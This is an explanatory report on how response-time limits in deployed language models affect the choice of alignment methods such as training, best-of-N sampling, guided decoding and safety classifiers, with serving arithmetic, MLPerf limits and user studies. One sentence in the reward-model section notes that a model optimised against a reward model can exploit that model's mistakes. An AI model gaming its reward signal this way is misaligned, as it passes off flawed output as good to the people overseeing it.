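# Response-time limits in deployed language models and the choice of alignment and sampling methods

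## How a deployed model produces a reply, and where alignment can be added

A large language model is a neural network that generates text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. Companies run these models on servers, and people use them through chat windows or other programs connect to them through an interface. Latency is the time a user or program waits between sending a request and receiving the reply, or a stated part of that time. Alignment is the work of getting a model to behave as its developers and users want, for example to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

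Response-time limits affect the choice of alignment method because some methods run while the user waits. A developer can train a model to answer more carefully, or have the server generate several replies and return the best one. The second option adds computation to every request, and how much longer the user waits as a result depends on how the server generates replies.

### From request to reply

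When a request reaches the server, it first joins a queue. On idle hardware the wait is close to zero. Under heavy load it can make up most of the delay before the first word appears, as Gaikwad (2026) points out in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a draft glossary that is not an adopted Internet standard.

The model then reads the prompt, a phase called prefill. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) describes the simplest form of prefill as a single forward pass, in which all the input tokens go through all the layers of the network once. The processor can work on the tokens in parallel because the whole prompt is available from the start, but longer prompts still take longer to process.

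Inside each layer, an operation called attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The layer computes a key and a value for every token. It compares a later token's "query" vector with an earlier token's key to determine how much weight the earlier token gets, then multiplies the earlier token's value by that weight. A token's keys and values stay the same when more text arrives after it, so the server computes them once per request and keeps them in memory, in the KV cache.

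Next comes decoding, in which the model writes the reply one token at a time. At each step it takes in the latest token, reads the cache and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, and the step repeats until the model produces an end marker or hits a length limit. (The common rules, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Beyond Tokens*, include temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and top-p, which drops the unlikely tail.) The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

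P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The model needs each token before it can generate the next, so the decoding steps cannot run in parallel. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that decoding accounts for most of the latency of a single request.

Most chat products use streaming, in which the server sends each token as soon as the model generates it, so the user can start reading before the reply is finished. Streaming does little for a program that needs the complete reply before it can act.

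### How the delays add up

Time to first token is the wait before the first piece of the reply appears. In Ramani and Tantawi's model it is the sum of the queue wait, the prefill and one decoding step; a user far from the server also waits for the network. Time per output token is the average gap between successive tokens after that. NVIDIA's *Metrics* page, part of the documentation for its benchmarking tool, relates them to the total as follows:

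total time = time to first token + (output tokens − 1) × time per output token

MLCommons (2026), which runs the industry benchmark MLPerf for AI hardware, sets response-time limits for the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B. The "interactive" scenario allows 2 seconds to the first token and 15 milliseconds for each token after it. Replies in the test average 1,250 tokens. A reply of that length that just meets both limits takes 2 + 1,249 × 0.015, or about 20.7 seconds, and the first token accounts for a tenth of that time. In the looser "server" scenario, which allows 3 seconds and 80 milliseconds, the same reply takes about 103 seconds. For long replies, a small change in the time per output token therefore affects the total more than a second saved at the start.

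These are 99th-percentile limits, so 99 of every 100 requests must meet them. Tail latency is the wait for the slowest requests, and an average can hide it.

If the server doesn't stream, the whole reply arrives at once and time to first token equals total time. If the model reasons before answering, the user may never see the first tokens it generates, so *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) measures a separate "time to first visible token". In Gaikwad's glossary, a safety filter on the prompt adds to the time to first token, and one on the reply adds to the total time. But a filter that must check the complete reply before the user sees any of it also delays the first word, because it prevents streaming. The user's wait for that word then rises from perhaps a second to the time needed to produce the whole reply.

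### Why servers handle requests in batches

Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are inefficient when they handle one request at a time. Each decoding step reads all of the model's weights from memory to produce a single token, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of the step. Batching requests uses more of the chip's computing capacity because the requests share one reading of the weights. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmarks in which a lone request uses 5–10% of that capacity, while a batch of 64 on a small model uses 80–90%.

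Modern servers form these batches continuously. After every step, finished requests leave and waiting ones can join, so a short request does not have to wait for a longer one in the same batch to finish. But each added request makes the step slightly longer. Ramani and Tantawi model the time for one step as a fixed amount plus a constant for each request in the batch, a linear relationship that several earlier experiments also found. Bigger batches therefore raise throughput, the number of tokens the server produces per second across all users, but slow each individual reply.

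A latency limit restricts how far the operator can push this trade-off, and it can reduce throughput sharply. Lian and colleagues ran a 32-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs and varied how finely the server slices up long prompts, as a stand-in for a limit on time to first token. Under back-to-back requests from software agents, their tightest setting cut throughput from 5,130 tokens per second to 2,050 with 64,000-token contexts, and by 15% with 8,000-token contexts. The loss was only 1.9% under traffic paced like that of human users and at a setting typical of production, because the server had capacity to spare. These figures describe one mechanism and shouldn't be generalized to all latency limits.

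Prompts are sliced this way because prefill and decoding interfere with each other. A long prompt that enters the batch delays every reply already under way. Hao AI Lab (2025) reports that one large prefill raises the time per output token to 2 to 30 times its normal level. Slicing the prompt into chunks reduces the delay, as does running prefill and decoding on separate machines. The lab pioneered this separation and now describes it as the default in almost every production-grade serving framework. *Beyond the Buzz* (Mitra, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) finds that large-scale deployment is still limited because the arrangement is hard to tune. The two accounts are compatible, since a framework can support a feature that few of its users turn on.

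Memory also limits batch size. Kwon and colleagues calculated that a 13-billion-parameter model of 2022 needed 800 kilobytes of KV cache per token. Newer designs need less per token but handle much longer texts. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives a cache size of about 4 gigabytes for one 32,000-token request to Llama-3.1-8B. That model's weights take up about 16 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte GPU has room for about fifteen such requests at once. An alignment method that keeps several candidate replies in memory leaves less room for other users' requests.

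The cache also saves work between requests. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server can keep the keys and values for the shared part and run prefill only on the rest. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used open-source serving program, describes real coding-agent traffic in which the median prompt was 142,000 tokens, the median reply was 444, and the server could reuse over 96% of the input. *Crossflow* (2026) observes that a long prompt with a cached beginning may need less prefill than a short new one. A page of behavioural rules added for alignment at the start of every prompt therefore needs full prefill only once, and adds very little computation to later requests while it stays in the cache.

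### Two places to align a model

Training-time alignment changes the model's weights so that it behaves as intended with no extra work per request. Inference-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged and does extra work on each request during inference, when the trained model is run to produce a reply. Both kinds of method commonly use a reward model, a second network that scores how good or acceptable people would find a reply to a given prompt.

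Developers train a reward model to score replies using human comparisons. Annotators choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model's scores until they predict those choices. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the replies' scores. If A scores one point higher than B, this probability is about 73%.

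A reward model's score is only a proxy for how good a reply is. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) notes that annotators in two well-known projects agreed with each other just 68% and 72% of the time, and that a language model optimised against a reward model can exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) includes this problem in its definition of inference-time alignment, in which the designer cannot observe the true reward and has to use an imperfect model of it.

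Even a perfect score would be a poor thing to maximise on its own. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum would then be a model that puts all its probability on the single top-scoring reply, or on a few that tie for first place. In practice models pushed this way become repetitive and less fluent. The standard remedy is to charge a price for moving away from the original model. For a given prompt, the goal is to find the distribution q over replies that maximises

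E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(q ‖ π)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete reply, π(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives to y, and r(x,y) is the reward for y. E is the average over replies drawn from q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ π), measures how much q differs from π and is the average of log(q(y|x)/π(y|x)) over replies drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as q gives more probability to replies that are rare under π. The positive number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

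This problem has an exact solution:

π∗(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible replies, Z(x), gives true probabilities. π∗ is the optimum because the goal above can be rewritten as β·log Z(x) − β·KL(q ‖ π∗). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the KL divergence being subtracted is smallest when q equals π∗.

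For example, a model might give a curt reply with probability 0.9 and a helpful one with probability 0.1, with rewards of 0 and 2. With β = 1, the helpful reply's weight becomes 0.1 × e², or 0.74, against 0.9 for the curt one, and its probability rises to 45%. With β = 0.5 it reaches 86%, and with β = 4 only 15%. The solution approaches pure reward maximisation as β shrinks towards zero and the original model as β grows. (Some papers, including *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), write β for the inverse of this quantity.) The formula only reweights replies the model can already produce, so a reply with zero probability under π also has zero probability under π∗. Huang and colleagues prove that the result any inference-time method can guarantee depends on how well the original model covers the good replies.

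We can't sample from π∗ directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ replies of a hundred tokens. Every practical method is therefore an approximation. Korbak and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and decoding-time methods can both approximate the same target, which is the most important point for latency.

Training approximates π∗ once, by adjusting the weights until the model's ordinary output is close to it. After that, each request requires generating only one reply. Inference-time methods start again from π on every request. The simplest is to discard an unacceptable reply and generate another. Best-of-N, a similar method, generates N replies and returns the one that scores highest. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) treats the general task as sampling approximately from π∗ with N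 draws from the original model. Other methods adjust the probabilities token by token. The exact adjustment for the next token would require averaging over everything that might follow, as Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, so these methods give up some accuracy and use an estimate that takes less computation.

Wang and colleagues call inference-time methods the more efficient choice, which is fair if efficiency means less computation for training. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, add that a developer can switch objectives without retraining and can often align a model without access to its weights. But inference-time methods usually need more computation per request, and a busy product repeats that extra computation millions of times.

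Most products train the model and then apply another method at inference time, and the two interact. *InfAlign* (2024) shows that standard training is suboptimal for a model that will later run under best-of-N, and that training the model for that procedure improves its win rate by up to 3–8%.

Pan and colleagues sort training-free methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding. The table follows that order and adds training and reasoning.

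| Family of methods | Where the extra work falls | Effect on the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Training the weights | Before deployment | None by itself |
| Rules or examples in the prompt | Prefill | Slightly later first token, less with caching |
| Safety classifier on the prompt | Before or alongside prefill | Later first token if the server waits for the verdict |
| Reasoning before the answer | Decoding, ahead of the visible reply | Later first visible token |
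| Guided decoding | Every decoding step | Higher time per output token |
| Best-of-N | Decoding of N replies, then scoring | No streaming; the whole reply arrives at the end |
| Safety classifier on the reply | During or after decoding | Small if it runs alongside; no streaming if it needs the full reply |

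## Setting a response-time limit for the product

A method that adds three seconds to every reply may be acceptable in a chat window but unusable in a phone call, so a team needs a response-time limit before it can compare methods. The team has to specify the number of seconds, which part of the wait the limit covers, and what share of requests must meet it. User studies can help the team choose the number of seconds, but they leave a lot of room for judgement.

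### How people react to waiting

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested text chat and analysed results from 240 US adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each person completed three tasks, such as writing a slogan or improving a draft email, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The software delayed the first token by 2, 9 or 20 seconds, with the same delay for all of a person's tasks. The text then streamed at 25 tokens per second for everyone.

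People who waited 2 seconds for replies rated them less thoughtful (5.76 on a seven-point scale) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the replies less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44). The paper's abstract reports the same difference in usefulness between the 2-second and 20-second groups, but the pairwise tests support only the comparison with 9 seconds. Delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings, which included trust and clarity, or on how many prompts people sent.

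These differences are small, and the model was the same in every group. Participants' comments suggest that slower replies scored higher because some people took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 31% interpreted it this way, while 14% suspected a technical fault, mostly after the longest waits.

Spoken conversation gave the opposite result. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people at a university talked to nine characters in virtual reality, such as a hotel receptionist. The characters began to answer 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds after the person stopped speaking, and every participant experienced all three delays. When nothing filled the silence, people found the characters less engaging and less competent at 6.5 seconds than at 1.5, and were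 less willing to talk to them again. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose a favourite character that had answered in 1.5 seconds, compared with the 18 expected by chance.

The researchers also tested two ways to disguise the wait. A thinking gesture with a phrase like "Hmm, let's see" made the characters seem quicker at the two longer delays, but it did not significantly improve ratings of engagement or competence. A loading icon with a sound had no significant effect on any rating.

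Both studies can be right because silence means something different in speech than in text. People in conversation usually answer each other in under a second. The research that Maslych and colleagues review suggests that a reply starts to feel unnatural after two seconds, and that a silence of more than four can signal a breakdown. Text chat has no such expected timing, and users can reread the task while they wait.

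Participants in the virtual reality study could also compare a fast character with a slow one, while those in the chat study had nothing to compare their delay with. The chat participants were also paid volunteers with no deadline. Real users of a chat product can often compare it with a faster competitor, so the chat study probably overstates how patient they would be. It does show that a wait of several seconds doesn't necessarily make a text reply seem worse.

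The chat study also makes slower alignment methods harder to test. If a team adds a method that takes seven seconds and users then rate the replies as more thoughtful, the delay alone could explain the improvement. The team should give both versions the same delay, or have the replies rated by people who didn't wait for them.

### Limits by type of product

Evidence on turn-taking suggests that a voice product should start answering within about two seconds of the end of the user's speech, and preferably within one. Only part of that time is available for the language model. Maslych and colleagues' system took an average of 1.47 seconds to transcribe the speech, generate a reply with a small model and turn it into audio.

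The limits in the MLPerf benchmark are the nearest thing to an industry standard for text. MLCommons explains how it chose them in its notes on the test for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The limits for chat and general use are 2 seconds to the first token and 100 milliseconds for each later token, or about 480 words per minute, faster than people usually read. For code assistants and real-time creative tools, the limits are 0.5 seconds and 30 milliseconds. Even at that speed, a 20-token code suggestion takes 0.5 + 19 × 0.03, or about 1.1 seconds, to arrive in full.

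Reading speed matters for the choice of method. If the text already appears faster than the user can read it, a method that increases the time per token from 20 to 40 milliseconds barely affects the reader, but a program that needs the complete reply waits almost twice as long.

The latest round of the benchmark is version 6.1. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page cites results retrieved on 16 September 2026, and NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the limits:

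| Model | Server scenario | Interactive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 s to first token, 80 ms per token | 1.5 s, 15 ms |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3 s, 80 ms | 2 s, 20 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 s, 100 ms | 0.5 s, 30 ms |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 s, 200 ms | None listed |
| Qwen3-VL 235B (images and text) | 12 s per query | 1.5 s per query |

The interactive limit for GPT-OSS 120B is looser in this round than the 15 milliseconds MLCommons announced in March for the previous one. These limits exist so that hardware makers can compete on equal terms. They are a fair guide to what the industry considers ordinary service, but they don't measure what users will tolerate.

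Tight response-time limits reduce throughput. On DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA lists a preview system of 72 Vera Rubin GPUs at 1,183,327 tokens per second with no latency limit, 1,175,890 under the server limits and 652,750 under the interactive limits. The server limits reduced this system's throughput by less than 1%, and moving from the server limits to the interactive ones cut it by 44%. On 288 of the older GB300 GPUs, the server limits reduced throughput by 25%. A team shouldn't adopt the interactive limits just to be safe, because it may then need nearly twice the hardware even before adding an alignment method.

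An agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task, needs a limit on the whole task. Suppose it makes 20 calls in sequence, each producing 200 tokens. If every call just meets the server limits for DeepSeek-R1, each takes 2 + 199 × 0.08, or 17.9 seconds, and the task takes about six minutes. Under the interactive limits, the same task takes 90 seconds. MLCommons added the interactive scenario partly with real-time agentic reasoning in mind. The agent's tools, such as web searches or test runs, add to both totals.

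Overnight batch work has a deadline for the whole job but no limit for any single reply. MLPerf covers it with an "offline" scenario, which AIwire (2025), a trade publication, describes as focused on throughput. A company that wants a million 500-token replies in eight hours needs about 17,400 tokens per second. Generating eight candidates for each reply and keeping the best raises that to about 139,000, which costs more but doesn't keep any user waiting.

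A product can also have more than one limit. For example, ChatGPT has routed harder questions to a slower mode, and some providers sell faster service at a higher price.

### Why the limit is a percentile

If 95 of every 100 replies start after 1 second and the other five start after 15 seconds, the average wait is 1.7 seconds. The product would meet a 2-second limit on the average, even though one request in twenty waits 15 seconds. It would fail a 2-second limit at the 99th percentile.

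Slow requests also tend to cluster at busy times, when queues are long and the most people are affected. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists among the principles behind a newer benchmark that latency "always explodes as utilization peaks" and that "measuring averages ignores reality".

The 99th percentile is a common choice, but it still allows 10,000 slow replies a day in a product that receives a million daily requests. A stricter percentile requires more spare capacity and more data to check. In a test of 1,000 requests, only about ten fall beyond the 99th percentile and one beyond the 99.9th, so a short test gives a poor estimate of either.

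Setting separate limits for the first token and for later tokens can also understate how many users get a slow reply. If each limit allows 1% of requests to miss it, and different requests miss each one, 2% of requests are slow even though the product meets both limits. A safer measure is the share of requests that meet every limit, often called goodput. In an example from Modular's *Key metrics for LLM inference*, four of six requests meet limits of 200 milliseconds to the first token and 3 seconds in total, so goodput is 67%.

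A team that misses its limit can sometimes speed up its slowest responses without giving up an alignment method. The software company Red Hat tuned the settings of a server running GPT-OSS 120B and cut the 99th-percentile time to first token from 3.4 seconds to 2.1, which is below the 3-second server limit.

### How slow calls add up in an agent

A percentile that suits single replies can be too weak for an agent. If each call has a 1% chance of being slow and the calls are independent, the chance that a 20-call task meets at least one slow call is

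1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If each task involves 20 calls and each call independently has a 5% chance of being slow, about 64% of tasks will have at least one slow call. To keep that share at 1%, only 0.05% of calls can be slow, so the team would have to apply the limit at the 99.95th percentile of response times.

Treating slow calls as independent is a simplification. If the server is overloaded for a few minutes, one task may have several slow calls while most tasks have none. In the extreme case, either all the calls in a task are slow or none are, so only 1% of tasks are affected, but their users wait far longer. For a real product, the share of affected tasks is between 1% and 20%, and the team has to measure it on complete tasks.

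One slow call matters less in a long task than in a short one. If a normal call takes 2 seconds and a slow one takes 10, a 20-call task with one slow call takes 48 seconds instead of 40, which the user may not notice. A safety check that adds 0.4 seconds to each call also adds 8 seconds, but it does so on every 20-call task. For agents, then, the average time a method adds to each call matters as well as how long the slowest calls take.

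### Dividing the limit between the parts of the system

The language model usually has less time than the full limit because other parts of the system add delay. *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (2026), a draft on how to measure these systems, points out that time to first token depends on where it is measured. A measurement on the user's device includes delays from the network, the gateway that receives requests and any inspection of the prompt, which a measurement at the program that runs the model leaves out. A team that sets a 2-second limit for users but checks it at the model therefore misses several of the delays users experience.

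Airbnb works under a much tighter limit. It screens what its users write for violations of its policy on transparent pricing before the text goes live. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, published in November 2026 by the engineers Gibson and Elmalaha, reports that the screening score must come back within 200 milliseconds and compares several models on 10,000 examples.

The 200-millisecond limit ruled out the strongest general-purpose models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a median response time of about 900 milliseconds even with little reasoning, and their 99th percentile was several seconds. Small open-weight models were fast enough but made too many mistakes. A longer prompt with worked examples helped them only modestly and made them slower.

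Airbnb solved this by training a small model, Gemma4-E2B, which has 2 billion effective parameters, for this one task. Training on hundreds of thousands of examples raised the model's F1 score from 0.563 to 0.902, about level with the best commercial models. F1 combines the share of flagged items that break the rule with the share of violations caught, and a perfect score is 1. The trained model's median response time was 35 milliseconds, and its 99th percentile was about 85 milliseconds.

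Gibson and Elmalaha measured these times at the server-side gateway. A check that takes 85 milliseconds leaves about 115 of the 200 milliseconds for the network and anything else outside that measurement. A second check of the same speed, run after the first, would use most of that remainder. The task is also easier to speed up than chat, because the classifier returns a single score rather than a written reply.

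A chat product has more time to divide. Take a support assistant for an online shop, with prompts of 2,000 tokens and streamed replies of 300 tokens. The company wants 99% of requests to show their first token within 2 seconds and finish within 10. These figures are invented, but they are close to the limits above, and the company might divide the time like this:

| Part of the wait | Time allowed |
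|---|---|
| Network | 150 ms |
| Gateway and checks on the prompt | 250 ms |
| Queue | 500 ms |
| Prefill and first token | 600 ms |
| Reserve before the first token | 500 ms |
| **First token appears** | **2,000 ms** |
| Other 299 tokens, at 20 ms each | 5,980 ms |
| Reserve after the first token | 2,020 ms |
| **Reply complete** | **10,000 ms** |

Holding each part to its share of the limit on 99% of requests isn't enough to guarantee the total on 99% of requests. If the network, the gateway, the queue and prefill each overrun on a different 1% of requests, 4% of requests have an overrun somewhere. The reserve absorbs small overruns. To guarantee the total without relying on the reserve, the company would have to hold each of the four parts to its share on 99.75% of requests.

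An alignment method has to fit into the remaining reserve. A method that runs before the first token can take up to half a second here, minus any time needed for overruns. A method that slows decoding can use the later reserve, which is about 6.8 milliseconds per token when spread over the 299 remaining tokens. The time per output token could then rise by about a third, from 20 milliseconds to almost 27, before the complete reply missed its limit.

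## Calculating what a technique adds to time and cost

The shop's budget leaves about half a second to spare before the first token and 6.8 milliseconds on each later one. Whether a method fits depends on how fast the hardware can read the model from memory and how many other requests share that hardware.

### The speed limit set by memory

Every decoding step reads the model's weights, so a step takes at least as long as the reading:

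time per step ≥ size of the weights / memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory per second. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter takes up 70 gigabytes, and NVIDIA's H100 GPU reads 3.35 terabytes per second. Reading the whole model once for each token therefore takes at least 70/3,350 seconds, or about 21 milliseconds, which limits a single reply to about 48 tokens per second. Storing the model at 16 bits per parameter doubles the minimum time per token.

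*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to phones. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 4 gigabytes, so a phone that reads about 77 gigabytes per second from memory can generate at most 19 tokens per second, even with a faster processor. Current flagship phones reach similar speeds.

Actual steps take longer than the bound, partly because each step also reads the KV cache of every request in the batch. For Llama-3.1-8B, an H100 needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights and 1.2 milliseconds to read the cache of one 32,000-token request. With fifteen such requests, reading the caches takes 18 milliseconds.

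Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, have a lower minimum time per token. Mixtral 8x7B uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters per token, so a server generating a single reply needs to read only those 12.9 billion for each token. But different tokens use different parts of the model, so as a batch grows, the server soon has to read most of the weights. Generating a second or third reply on an otherwise idle server therefore adds more time with these models than with models that use every parameter for every token.

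An operator can also split the model across several GPUs, which read their shares at the same time. Two H100s bring the 70-billion-parameter model's minimum down to 10.4 milliseconds. But the GPUs must exchange results within every layer. If an 80-layer model does this twice per layer and each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the exchanges alone add 1.6 milliseconds per token and cap the speed at 625 tokens per second. Kozyrakis (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, concludes that exchange delays must fall to around one microsecond, or the extra bandwidth is wasted. With good enough hardware, he expects more than 2,000 tokens per second for each user, but he thinks 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms.

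### Why extra replies can be almost free

The number of replies that can share one reading of the weights depends on how much arithmetic each reply needs. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every reply in the batch. At 16 bits a weight is two bytes, so a lone reply needs only one operation per byte read. Engineers call this ratio arithmetic intensity, and it determines which of two ceilings applies:

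operations per second ≤ the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

A graph of this limit against arithmetic intensity rises in a straight line and then goes flat, hence the name roofline. Lian and colleagues list NVIDIA's older A100 GPU at 312 trillion operations per second, with a memory bandwidth of 2.039 terabytes per second. The line goes flat where the two ceilings meet, at 312/2.039, or about 153 operations per byte. With 16-bit weights, a batch of N replies has an intensity of roughly N, so in theory about 150 replies could share each reading of the weights before arithmetic became the bottleneck. Prefill can reach the flat part with a single request, because a 2,000-token prompt supplies 2,000 tokens' worth of arithmetic for each reading.

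Real servers run out of slack earlier because of the caches. Even so, there is a lot of it at small batch sizes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, measured a 32-billion-parameter model that generated 22.7 tokens per second when it wrote one solution to a maths problem. Writing 16 solutions at once took almost no longer. At 64, the wait grew slightly because of the larger caches. (Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large model to check in one pass, uses the same idle arithmetic to speed up a single reply.)

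Those measurements apply to small batches. Commercial operators try to keep their batches large, and when they succeed, other customers' requests already use the spare capacity that made 16 solutions nearly free.

### The example product on a busy server

On a typical request, the shop's support assistant shows its first token after 0.5 seconds and then generates 50 tokens per second, or one every 20 milliseconds. A 300-token reply is complete after 0.5 + 299 × 0.02, or about 6.5 seconds. The limits of 2 and 10 seconds apply to the 99th percentile, so the typical request must be well below them.

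Fifty tokens per second is a realistic speed for a large commercial model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens per second, and Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 47. The half-second wait for the first token is more optimistic, since Vercel lists a latency of 3.4 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. Half a second suits a smaller model that answers without reasoning first.

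Suppose the shop runs its own 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits on two H100s. Each step takes 12 milliseconds plus 0.25 milliseconds for every reply in progress. These numbers are invented, but the fixed part is just above the 10.4-millisecond bound, and the formula has the same linear form as Ramani and Tantawi's model. The machine costs $13.96 an hour, the cloud price for two H100s that Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, uses. If the number of replies in progress stays constant, the shop gets the following:

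| Replies in progress | Time per token | Speed for each user | Throughput | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.25 ms | 82 tokens/s | 82 tokens/s | $47.50 |
| 8 | 14 ms | 71 tokens/s | 571 tokens/s | $6.79 |
| 32 | 20 ms | 50 tokens/s | 1,600 tokens/s | $2.42 |
| 64 | 28 ms | 36 tokens/s | 2,286 tokens/s | $1.70 |
| 128 | 44 ms | 23 tokens/s | 2,909 tokens/s | $1.33 |

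Generating 32 replies at once instead of 1 makes each user's tokens arrive 39% more slowly and cuts the cost per token by 95%. Going from 32 to 128 more than halves the speed and cuts the remaining cost by only 45%. The assistant generates 32 at once, which achieves most of the saving while text still appears faster than people read.

Suppose the shop wants to generate eight candidate replies for each request and return the best one. An engineer who tests this at night, with no other traffic, sees the time per token rise from 12.25 to 14 milliseconds. The candidates finish about half a second later than a single reply would, so the method appears to add almost no overhead.

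In the daytime, 32 requests are in progress and each needs eight candidates, for a total of 256 candidates. The time per token rises to 76 milliseconds, and a complete reply takes 23 seconds. The shop could cap the batch at 32 candidates to keep the time per token at 20 milliseconds, but the machine would then work on only four requests at a time while the rest wait. Serving the same customers at the same speed would take eight machines. A paper that measures latency with one request at a time reports the night-time result.

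The limit on time per token also affects throughput. Lian and colleagues cite earlier work that found a throughput loss of 60–80% with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, and 85–93% with a limit of about 20, which is near the bandwidth bound, where the server can hardly batch. A product's loss depends on how far its limit is above the bound for its model and hardware. The shop's limit of 20 milliseconds is almost twice its bound, which leaves room for 32 replies. On one H100, where the bound is 21 milliseconds, the same limit would be impossible to meet.

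### The four costs of a technique

A technique can delay the first visible token, slow down the tokens after it, use more computation, or reduce the number of requests the server can handle. The user notices the first two directly. If a technique delays the first visible token by d seconds and adds s seconds to each later one, the assistant's reply is complete after

(0.5 + d) + 299 × (0.02 + s) seconds

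The other two costs reach the user only when the server is busy, but the operator pays for them either way.

| Cost | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Later first visible token | A 0.3-second check before the reply moves the first token from 0.5 to 0.8 s and the end from 6.5 to 6.8 s |
| Slower tokens | An extra 5 ms per token leaves the first token at 0.5 s and moves the end to 8.0 s |
| Extra computation | Eight candidates mean generating 2,400 tokens instead of 300 |
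| Lost server capacity | A reply that occupies its place for 9.5 s instead of 6.5 s cuts the machine's capacity from 4.9 requests per second to 3.4 |

The capacity figures come from Little's law in queueing theory, under which the number of requests in progress equals the number that arrive per second multiplied by the seconds each one stays. If the machine handles 32 requests at once and each reply takes 6.5 seconds, it can serve 32/6.5, or about 4.9, requests per second.

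Extra computation and lost capacity often occur together, but a technique can cause one without the other. A safety classifier on its own small GPU adds computation without reducing the main model's capacity. If the main server keeps a finished reply's cache in memory for three seconds while an outside service checks the text, it does no extra computation, but another request may have to wait for that memory.

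Comparing techniques by the number of tokens they generate doesn't show how much delay they add or how much server capacity they use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that, in one case, a method that used nine times as many tokens as another reached the same accuracy sooner because it generated them in parallel. That advantage could disappear on a full server.

### When extra computation costs money

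For a company that rents its own GPUs, the cost of a token depends on how much of the machine it uses:

cost per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens generated per second)

Patil measured this on real hardware, with random prompts of 512 tokens and replies of 256. Mixtral 8x7B on two H100s cost $15.25 per million output tokens when one request arrived per second, and $0.87 when 25 did. The same machine generated about 250 tokens per second in the first case and 4,500 in the second.

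A company with little traffic can therefore use alignment methods that generate many extra tokens for almost no extra money, while one with a lot of traffic pays for every extra token. At one request per second, generating eight candidates for each request would take about 2,000 tokens per second, which the machine could supply for the same rent. At 25 requests per second the machine is already full, and eight candidates would require roughly eight times the hardware. Most companies are somewhere between the two, and their traffic changes during the day. Patil also measured without any latency limit, so a real product would need more machines sooner than these figures suggest.

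A company that buys tokens through a provider's API doesn't get this benefit, because it pays the listed price for each token however busy the provider is. Eight candidates therefore cost eight times as much in output tokens as one. In return, the provider handles batching and queueing, and the customer's only capacity limit is the provider's rate limit.

### What faster and slower service costs

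Providers now let customers choose between throughput and latency by paying more for faster tokens, or less for a reply that may take hours. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates the highest speed a provider can offer at each cost per token by varying the batch size and the way the model is divided between chips.

Anthropic's fast mode runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the output speed. It increases output tokens per second but does not shorten the time to first token, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation. If the assistant's model offered the full speed-up, it would produce 125 tokens per second and finish the reply in 2.9 seconds instead of 6.5, but the customer would still wait half a second for the first word.

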